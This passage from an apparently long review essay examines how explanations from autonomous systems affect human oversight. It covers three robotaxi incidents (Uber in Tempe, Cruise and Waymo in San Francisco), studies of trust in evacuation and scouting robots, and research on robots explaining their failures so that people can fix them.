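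There is less evidence about what surgeons gain from explanations during an operation. Krieger argues that a silent robot would leave the surgeon guessing what was about to happen, but his own group built the system he is describing. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot with "transparent action selection logic" controlled the camera through complete operations on living subjects, and users reported a lower workload than with a human assistant. The robot also provided a better view, so its transparency may not have caused the lower workload.

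## Three robotaxi failures in situations the designers had not planned for

A surgeon supervising SRT-H stays beside the robot and can object to its next instruction, but a robotaxi often has nobody in the driver's seat. The person who needs to understand its behavior may be a remote assistant, a regulator or a firefighter whose road it is blocking. Three incidents, one in Tempe, Arizona, and two in San Francisco, have unusually detailed records of what the cars did and who understood it.

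Each incident raises the separate questions of whether investigators could reconstruct the car's decision, whether anyone could understand it early enough to step in, and whether the car, with whatever human help it had, could cope with the situation. These three incidents became known because they went badly, so the answers show how such failures happen but not how often.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose movements the car kept forgetting

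At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo driven by Uber's software, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

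Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, and it treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored all of that object's earlier positions.

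In an invented example, a person is 9 metres to the left of the car's path, then 7.6 metres away one second later, and 6.2 metres away one second after that. From these positions, the software can calculate a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and predict that the person will reach the car's path in about four seconds. If the software then changes the person's class, it uses only the latest position, and it can't calculate a speed from one position.

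The table shows how the software classified the woman in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
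| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds the car planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in its path and the plan no longer worked.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that one would cross only from measured movement, and only while the classification stayed the same. Uber knew that people crossed in such places and trained its operators to watch for them. Operators told the NTSB that they encountered such pedestrians routinely.

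### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the car held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

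After the delay, the car would brake up to those limits only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. It was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The delay probably mattered less than the discarded positions. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, so if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have been travelling at about 35 mph at impact. But the same limits would have let it stop from 44 mph in about 42 metres, so it needed to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction within about the next three and a half seconds could have saved her.

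Investigators could therefore reconstruct the decision almost step by step, and they traced it to rules people had written. Those rules had been just as readable before the crash, so an engineer could have asked how the software would handle an object whose classification kept changing. But the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately assessed the risks of its software's limitations.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, to treat crossing the road outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. It still used named classes, so using them had not made the failure inevitable. But Uber tested the changes on the accident that had prompted them, so the result is weak evidence that the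 software would handle another unfamiliar situation.

### What the operator could have known

A tablet showed the operator the route and the car's movement. Nothing on it required her attention in the minutes before the crash, and the car gave no alert when the one-second delay began. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB judged that her distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

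Displaying the software's reasoning would not necessarily have helped. A list that changed from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle" might have made an attentive operator suspicious, but she would have had to look away from the road to read it, and a plain warning would have required less of her attention.

The Volvo came with such a warning, along with automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it drove, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulation, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic because Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that a simple backup controller could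 have helped even if nobody understood why the main system was failing.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong rule after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

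Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had correctly tracked the woman and the other vehicle before they collided. It then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car had failed to detect where the woman was and had misjudged its own position.

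Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash. But the type of impact was a poor guide to whether it was safe to move. "Pulled over because of a side impact" would have been a faithful explanation, since the car would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the impact differently. The explanation would still have been wrong about what had happened. The test car with CW-Net made a similar mistake when it reported a stopped vehicle on an empty track.

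A better rule might be to stay still after a collision until the car has located every person it was tracking just before impact. That rule is as readable as the old one, so keeping the rules simple did not cause the car's failure. It would also resemble what a careful human driver does. Exponent concluded that a human would have handled the situation better, though it accepted that the car could not have predicted the first collision.

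Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in little more than four seconds. In that time, a remote assistant who saw the message "side impact, pulling over" would have had to doubt it, check the cameras and stop the car. If the car had been required to wait for a person's approval before moving again, the assistant could have checked first. Human confirmation is well suited to this situation because it would require only one decision about one car after a serious collision.

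### What Cruise told the regulators

The next day, Cruise shared the car's video of the dragging with officials, but connection problems kept some of them from seeing the car move again. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that Cruise's staff "did not verbally point out these facts", according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Fortune reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, which was true but left out the movement that Cruise's own software had caused.

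IoT World Today cites Quinn Emanuel's explanation that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting reports that their car had caused the accident. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging.

Officials who did not know the car had moved again would naturally ask whether it could have avoided hitting the woman. They had no reason to ask whether other Cruise cars would also pull over with someone underneath. An incomplete explanation can leave a dangerous rule in use even when a full reconstruction is possible. Laws that require logs to be kept help, but someone also has to point out which part of a log matters.

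Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions in detail but almost none of its dealings with General Motors. The public version of Exponent's analysis is also redacted, as Koopman (2024) points out, so outside engineers can check only some of its reasoning.

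### San Francisco, 2025: a rule for dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had planned for dark traffic lights by having its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. But a car could also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and would wait for an answer.

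Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made a total of 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops were due to traffic or other drivers, so the total doesn't measure how often the confirmation system failed. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson says that the company's staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

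### Why confirmation failed for hundreds of cars at once

A team that answers one car quickly can keep hundreds waiting if they all send requests at the same time. Suppose a company has ten remote assistants who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. During a blackout, each car drives for ten minutes on average before it reaches a dark traffic light and requests a check by a person. The table gives the results once the queue has settled. All the numbers are invented.

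| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute at the start | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 30 seconds | about 5 |
| 400 | 40 | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 800 | 80 | 30 minutes | 600 |

With 400 cars, the team receives 40 requests in the first minute and answers 20, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue don't make new requests, so the queue stops growing when it reaches 200 cars. The other 200 then make 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the team can answer. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 200 ÷ 20 = 10 minutes.

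Eight times as many cars are waiting, and they wait about 60 times as long. The stationary cars also block traffic, which can make each scene harder to judge. If an answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the team can give only about 13 answers a minute, and 267 of the 400 cars will be standing still.

Doubling the team to 20 assistants would barely keep up with 400 cars. It may take less work to answer the cars' shared question once for all of them. If one person marks the whole district as blacked out, and the cars then need confirmation only a tenth as often, 400 cars will make four requests a minute, which the original team of 10 can easily handle.

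Waymo has since adopted a similar solution. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights triggers an internal alert. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. They served a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to KQED. Waymo's filing doesn't include the number of requests or the response times during the blackout, so outsiders can't calculate how large a team it would have needed.

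### Different people needed different explanations

The cars stopped because they were waiting for answers, and this immediate cause was easy to reconstruct. An assistant could also understand each request as it arrived. It took longer to recognise that hundreds of cars had the same problem, which no explanation of a single car's decision would have revealed. Waymo's managers needed a count of requests across the fleet, and the new alert is based on that count.

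A display reading "waiting for confirmation" would have shown emergency crews why a car had stopped, but they needed it moved. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describe an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo car. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine, although the city had twice messaged the company to avoid the area. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that evening, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

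The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA warns that its staff kept these records for purposes other than measuring the cars' effects, and that those effects are hard to separate from the power cut's. SFMTA counts at least four cases in which emergency workers moved the cars, while Waymo knows of two.

California has since changed its rules to require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Officials can also send an electronic order to keep cars out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The emergency provisions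 took effect on 1 July 2026. They improve recovery by letting people direct the cars, whether or not anyone understands why the cars stopped. But a fast answer may not be enough. A deputy fire chief told the city hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car at all.

### More human help or less?

After the blackout, experts disagreed about whether robotaxis need more human backup. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that they do. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she says remote staff exist for when a car does not respond as it should, and that the federal government should require backup for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer.

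Waymo's figures give Riggs some support. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the company responded by letting them proceed with fewer checks. However, it does not state how many of those crossings followed a person's confirmation, so the total can't show how well the cars would have managed alone.

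Removing checks also makes a car more likely to continue when it should stop, as the Cruise car did. Waymo had a similar problem in November 2026. California barred its cars from freeways after some had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

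The right number of checks depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and how many cars might need a check at once. A car that has just hit someone should wait for a human operator's answer before moving, because such collisions are rare and moving could kill the person it hit. One car can reasonably wait at a traffic light that has gone dark, but it would be dangerous for hundreds to do so. The car therefore needs a safe option when no answer comes, such as clearing the junction and parking.

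### Would end-to-end driving have coped better?

Some engineers would blame the hand-written rules in all three incidents. In end-to-end driving, a single neural network learns to turn sensor data into steering and braking, without named classes or separate rules. Such a network might have kept the Tempe pedestrian's movement in its internal numbers even if it could not classify her. It might also have learned from human drivers how to take turns at a junction where the traffic lights are out.

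The argument is strongest for Tempe, where the system lost information between two stages that engineers had designed separately. Yet Uber repaired that fault without removing the stages. To handle the Cruise crash, a network would have needed to learn that a person who disappears in front of a car may be underneath it, and recordings of human driving contain few examples of that. Learning would have shortened Waymo's queue only if the company had also let the network proceed without asking for confirmation.

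One reason for doubt is that learned planners coped worse than rule-based ones in the altered nuPlan scenes described earlier. This evidence is indirect, because nuPlan planners usually receive a processed summary of the scene rather than raw camera images. Learning also can't make up for an input that engineers left out, as CW-Net's cyclist test showed.

Tesla, which favours end-to-end learning, also carried passengers in the San Francisco area, but its service is hard to compare with Waymo's because its cars had people behind the wheel. If those cars crossed dark junctions smoothly, the drivers may have been the reason. Tesla (2026) discussed Waymo's stoppages in a filing to the commission, but Tesla is a competitor.

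An end-to-end car would also have made the Tempe investigation harder. The NTSB could identify the moment when the label changed from "bicycle" to "other" and the rule that then discarded the woman's earlier positions. With a single network, investigators could replay the sensor data and change parts of it to see what affected the braking, but they might not find one faulty step to repair. Engineers would probably have to retrain the network on similar scenes and check that its driving elsewhere had not worsened.

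Researchers could compare the two kinds of system more fairly by testing both on recordings of the seconds before each incident, with many variations in what people and vehicles did. Volvo's 20 variations of the Tempe crash are a small example of this method. For the blackout, researchers would also have to simulate hundreds of cars and the assistants answering them, because a car that performs well alone could still have to wait for an assistant.

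## Whether explanations help people follow or overrule a robot

A remote assistant who receives a message such as "side impact, pulling over" has only seconds to decide whether to believe it. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a robot when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, while *overtrust* means relying on it when it is wrong. An explanation can help people tell when a robot is wrong, but it can also make the robot more persuasive whether or not it is right. In simulated evacuations, a short reason persuaded many more people to follow a robot, although the exit it recommended was no closer than the alternative. In simulated searches of dangerous buildings, explanations helped people catch a faulty robot's mistakes, but only when they contained evidence people could act on.

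### Following an unreliable robot out of a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports a well-known demonstration of overtrust. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A hidden researcher steered a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

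The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier. The researchers also ran smaller trials with other failures. In some, they told volunteers the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Of the six people in that trial, two squeezed past a couch into the room, two waited with the robot and two left by the emergency exit, according to Gizmodo Australia. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three used the marked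 exit.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered that the volunteers may have known they were not in danger, followed the robot out of politeness or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Most of the volunteers were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

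Following the robot was also more reasonable than it sounds. The volunteers' way in had filled with smoke, and in the main experiment the robot was pointing to an exit. The dark room is a clearer case of overtrust, but only six people faced it.

People followed the robot even after seeing it fail beforehand. Only mistakes during the emergency led some of them to refuse. An explanation may therefore have to overcome a strong tendency to follow the robot. We can't tell from the experiment whether an explanation would have made people more careful, because the robot never gave a reason for its route.

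### Reasons that nobody checked

People were much less forgiving of a robot's mistakes in a computer simulation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, analysed results from 319 online participants who followed a simulated robot through an office. When a fire alarm went off, they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the participants whom the robot had earlier guided efficiently, 71 per cent followed it, compared with 24 per cent of those it had taken on a pointless detour.

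Some participants received a message after the detour. Significantly more of them followed the robot when it displayed "This exit is closer" during the emergency. The exit was not closer, but they did not try to check. An apology for the detour or a promise to do better also worked during the emergency, although neither gave any information about the exits. The same apology and promise had no significant effect straight after the detour.

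Robinette and colleagues left out participants who could not recall the robot's message, so the results describe only people who had noticed it. The effect on a distracted crowd would probably be smaller.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) made the choice harder by adding a simulated crowd that ran the other way. As before, the robot had taken a detour earlier, and both exits were equally far away. Each message began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and about 60 people received each version.

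| How the message continued | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| No reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The group without a message came from an earlier study in the same simulated office. Significantly more people followed the robot after the last two messages than in that group. The increase from 12 to 25 per cent after the empty reason "Because I am a robot" could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that a plausible reason persuades people, but only weak evidence that an empty one does.

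The two evacuation studies can't show whether explanations improved anyone's judgement, because neither exit was better than the other. If the robot's exit had been on fire, "I know the closest exit" might have persuaded just as many people to go there. To measure calibrated trust, researchers need a robot that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested such a robot in an online game. A player and a robot searched a town in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building and reported it as safe or dangerous, and the player then chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear and taking it off each took about 30 seconds. A player who entered a dangerous building without the gear died and had to start the search again.

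One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes reported a dangerous building as safe. Some players received only the robot's assessment. Others also received its confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or the readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone.

A second paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), adds a group that received readings from the chemical sensor and camera but not from the microphone. Its averages for the other groups are almost exactly the same as those in the first paper, so the two papers appear to share most of their participants and should not count as independent evidence. The table gives the results for the robot with the faulty camera.

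| Explanation | Stated trust (1 to 7) | Decisions that followed the robot | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52% |
| Two sensors | 4.3 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43% |
| Three sensors | 6.1 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 94% |
| Confidence | 6.2 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97% |

The robot was wrong about 16.7 per cent of the time. A player who always followed it would have chosen correctly in 83.3 per cent of buildings, more than the players without explanations did. Those players knew the robot made mistakes but were poor at guessing when it was wrong.

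The averages also allow a rough estimate of how often players followed good advice and overruled bad advice. Let F be the percentage of all decisions in which a player followed correct advice, and G the percentage in which a player followed wrong advice. For the players without explanations,

F + G = 74.2

F + (16.7 − G) = 71.9

The second equation adds the two ways of being correct, following correct advice and overruling wrong advice. The solution is F = 64.7 and G = 9.5, so these players followed 64.7 ÷ 83.3 = 78 per cent of the correct advice and overruled (16.7 − 9.5) ÷ 16.7 = 43 per cent of the wrong advice.

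The same calculation gives 96 and 72 per cent for players who received the robot's confidence, and 91 and 66 per cent for those who received three sensor readings. So both explanations seem to have helped people follow the robot and overrule it. The estimates assume that every group met the robot's mistakes equally often, which may not be quite true because players who died searched the town again.

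Giving players two sensor readings barely helped, because if the camera had found no gunmen, a player who suspected it was faulty still could not tell whether any were there. The third reading, from the microphone, let the player see that it had picked up a hostile conversation.

When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference. Players made the correct choice 93.4 per cent of the time without an explanation and 87.8 per cent of the time when they were told the robot's confidence. That drop may be due to chance, but a stated confidence of, say, 78 per cent could also give people a reason to doubt a correct report.

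The benefit of explanations with the faulty robot is probably somewhat overstated. The players without explanations appear to have taken part in an earlier round, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the result. Wang and colleagues also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If some of them gave up because the explanations confused them, excluding them would make the explanations look more helpful than they were.

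### Why a confidence figure helped

The robot calculated its confidence from all its sensors, so its confidence fell when their readings conflicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of buildings contain gunmen and that the robot assumes its camera misses 30 per cent of them. The microphone picks up hostile talk in 60 per cent of buildings with gunmen and in 5 per cent of safe ones.

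If the camera finds nothing and the microphone picks up hostile talk, the two possibilities have these weights:

- **Gunmen:** 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.036
- **Safe:** 0.80 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.040

The robot's confidence that the building is safe is 0.040 ÷ 0.076, or about 53 per cent. If the microphone picks up only friendly talk, the same calculation gives 97 per cent. A robot that reports only the more likely possibility would call the building safe in both cases, but a player who saw the percentages would know to put on the gear in the first.

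The warning depends on another sensor working. If the gunmen chat in a friendly way, the robot will be 97 per cent confident in a wrong conclusion. In a situation its designers had not planned for, several sensors may fail together, or the assumed error rates may no longer apply.

A confidence figure also doesn't show how the robot reached its decision, so players who received it could avoid the robot's mistakes but could not have told an engineer that the camera was broken. They still reported understanding the robot's decisions about as well as players who received three sensor readings (5.5 and 5.7 out of 7).

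### More trust and worse decisions

Players who received the confidence figure were the best at overruling the faulty robot, which was wrong about one time in six. They also said they trusted it almost as much as they trusted the perfect one, which would look like overtrust if stated trust were the only measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that these players trusted the robot because its explanations made it more useful.

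Trust can also rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a robot reports that 100 buildings are safe, but 20 are dangerous. The numbers in this example are invented. At first the robot gives only its verdict on each building. Engineers then add a fluent explanation that is equally convincing whether the verdict is right or wrong.

| | Verdict only | With the fluent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.8 |
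| Safe buildings entered without gear | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Dangerous buildings entered with gear | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 76 |

With the explanation, people trust the robot more and follow it in 88 buildings instead of 70. If each change of gear takes a minute, they save 18 minutes. But they also enter 16 dangerous buildings unprotected instead of six. The explanation would still look successful in a survey or in a count of how often people followed the robot.

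Whether such an explanation helps depends on how often the robot is wrong. Let e be the robot's error rate, a the share of correct advice that people follow and r the share of wrong advice that they overrule. The share of correct decisions is

(1 − e) × a + e × r

In the example, the explanation raises a from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers r from 0.7 to 0.2. If the robot were wrong 5 per cent of the time, the share of correct decisions would rise from 79.5 to 86.5 per cent. If it were wrong more than one time in six, the explanation would make decisions worse. An explanation that improves decisions in familiar conditions can therefore do harm after a distribution shift, when the robot makes more mistakes and people most need to overrule it. The formula also counts every mistake equally, although entering a dangerous building unprotected is far worse than wasting a minute on gear.

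The robots in these experiments used fixed messages or sentence templates. The fluent text of a vision-language-action model may be as convincing when the robot is wrong as when it is right.

### Predicting what a robot will do

People who can predict a robot's actions may be able to step in before it makes a mistake. The online studies of CW-Net measured how well people could predict a car's actions, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) measured the same for two simulated robots that moved around a grid. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package. It lost one point for each move and extra points for driving through mud.

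After watching the taxi drive, 39 participants practised predicting its route on new grids. One group only drew the route, and another also explained its choice. A third group received a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it, because children who study wrong answers in mathematics often remember the lesson better.

Narayan scored the predictions partly by how much worse the predicted route was than the robot's best route. If each move adds one penalty point and mud adds three more, a four-move route through one muddy square totals seven points and a clean six-move detour totals six. Someone who predicts the muddy route is one point off.

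The study supported none of its six hypotheses. The three groups did about equally well immediately after the lesson and about a day later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the other group got worse. Narayan takes this as a sign that the methods help people remember, but only 30 participants returned for the second test, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

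The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they felt they had learned. In an earlier pilot, participants often found practice questions more informative when the questions confirmed what they already believed. This is a reason not to choose explanations by how helpful people find them, because people may prefer an explanation that leaves a wrong belief in place to one that corrects it.

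### The time it takes to read a reason

Explanations also take time, which can be dangerous in an emergency. Nayyar and colleagues tested two explanations for following their evacuation robot, a one-sentence reason and a paragraph about the emergency, the exits and the robot's camera. The paragraph was no more persuasive. About 39 per cent of people followed the robot after reading it, compared with 42 per cent after the single sentence.

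People who received the paragraph took 7.5 seconds longer to get out, a substantial delay given that people who received a similar short message in the first experiment took about 32 seconds in all. The delay is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.004 suggests, because the test statistic given with it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05.

A similar delay would matter more to someone supervising several robots. Suppose each drone in a search needs one decision a minute, and the supervisor takes eight seconds to read a short reason and answer. One person could then handle seven drones, but only three if a longer explanation added 7.5 seconds to each decision. Seven drones would then require almost 109 seconds of work every minute, so the supervisor would have to leave some waiting or approve their plans unread, and the longer explanation could increase the overtrust it was meant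 to prevent.

The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* notes that people who trust a machine too little spend so long watching it that they neglect other tasks, while people who trust it too much leave it alone for too long. An explanation that shows which robots need attention might therefore save a supervisor more time than it takes up.

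Shortening explanations as people gain experience can reduce the reading. Ibanez (2024) tested this in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time influence human supervision...* In a simulation, 40 students each supervised a robot searching a burning building for 11 victims. The robot made minor decisions itself and left morally sensitive ones to the student, such as whether to send firefighters in for a badly injured person. The student could overrule it at any time.

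For each of these decisions, the robot showed a text and a chart of the factors behind its choice of who should decide. Half the students saw the full version every time. For the others, both the text and the chart got shorter each time the same kind of decision came up.

Students given full explanations and those given shorter ones did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how often they overruled the robot. Those with full explanations overruled 6 per cent of the robot's choices about who should decide, and those with shorter ones overruled about 3 per cent. Every student received some explanation, so the result does not show that explanations are useless. The thesis also doesn't assess whether the students were right to overrule the robot, so the results don't show whether shorter explanations helped or harmed their judgement.

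Ibanez contrasts this with a 2023 study by Verhagen and colleagues, in which personalised explanations increased satisfaction and trust. Explanations adjusted to a person's performance sometimes made that performance worse, because the extra detail took time to read.

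## Explaining a failure so that someone can fix it

When a robot stops, the person beside it has to find out what went wrong and get it moving again. The porter in the flooded corridor isn't an engineer, and the cause may be something he can't see. If a short message gives him enough information to fix the problem, the robot can recover from a situation its policy couldn't handle alone. Planning software can use the same kind of message to repair a failed attempt, and engineers can trace failures back to the training data.

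### What a helper needs to know

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested what such a message should contain. In the simulation, a wheeled robot with one arm had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed in 30 ways, one for each combination of five objects and six causes. Some causes were visible in the room, while others were in the robot's hardware or software.

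Each participant saw the robot succeed three times, then diagnosed six failures without help. For the next 12 failures, participants received one of five kinds of message. These are examples for a hidden object, slightly reworded:

| Kind of message | Example |
|---|---|
| None | (no message) |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and surroundings | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
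| Failed action and history | The robot finished scanning the objects here but could not find the right one. |
| Failed action, surroundings and history | The robot finished scanning the objects here but could not find the right one because it is hidden from view. |

Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who had diagnosed everything correctly without help, which left 13 to 15 people for each kind of message. They measured how much each person's F1 score improved once the messages began.

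People were significantly better at identifying the fault when the robot's message described the surroundings than when it gave only the failed action. For example, "could not find the object" might mean that the milk is hidden or that it isn't there, which need different remedies. Messages about the surroundings also helped people choose the right remedy, but the reported improvement was over having no message, rather than over a message that gave only the failed action.

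The evidence for including the robot's history is weaker. People who received it did better than people who received no message, but the benefit may have come from having any message at all. The fullest messages were particularly useful for faults inside the robot, where they made people significantly better at identifying both the fault and the remedy.

Participants in the study looked at animated pictures and did not repair a real robot. Each fault had exactly one remedy, and the whole task took 20 to 40 minutes, or roughly a minute or two per failure. Someone helping a robot in a busy corridor may have less time and more possible remedies to choose from.

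### A new room with familiar faults

Das and colleagues wrote those messages by hand. They then trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of message from data such as the robot's distance from the object and the status of each action. After training on failures in the kitchen, the network produced exactly the right sentence for 82 per cent of the error records from an office that was not in its training data.

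The office failures had the same six causes as the kitchen failures, and every object and location in the office had a counterpart in the kitchen. The network had therefore generalised only to a new room, and Das and colleagues left new kinds of fault for future work. A robot with a seventh kind of fault would probably report one of these six.

In a second study with 41 people, the network's messages improved fault-finding about as much as the handwritten ones did. They also seemed to help people choose a remedy, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues had trained ten versions of the network and chosen the one that did best in the office, then used the same office in the study. The messages would probably be somewhat less accurate in another building.

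### Repairs planned from the robot's own log

A language model can also use a fault report to plan a repair. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) converts a robot's camera images, sounds and gripper readings into a written log and gives it to GPT-4. The model checks whether each step of the plan achieved its goal. If a step failed, the model searches earlier entries in the log for the cause. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan. It then writes a new plan that starts from the current state of the room.

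In one task, a simulated robot that was supposed to boil water reached the stove with an empty gripper. The log from eight seconds earlier recorded the sound of something falling, so GPT-4 concluded that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated failures. Execution failures were steps that went wrong, such as dropping the pot, and planning failures were mistakes in the plan, such as turning on the wrong burner. The table shows what percentage of failures GPT-4 explained correctly and what percentage it repaired with a new plan.

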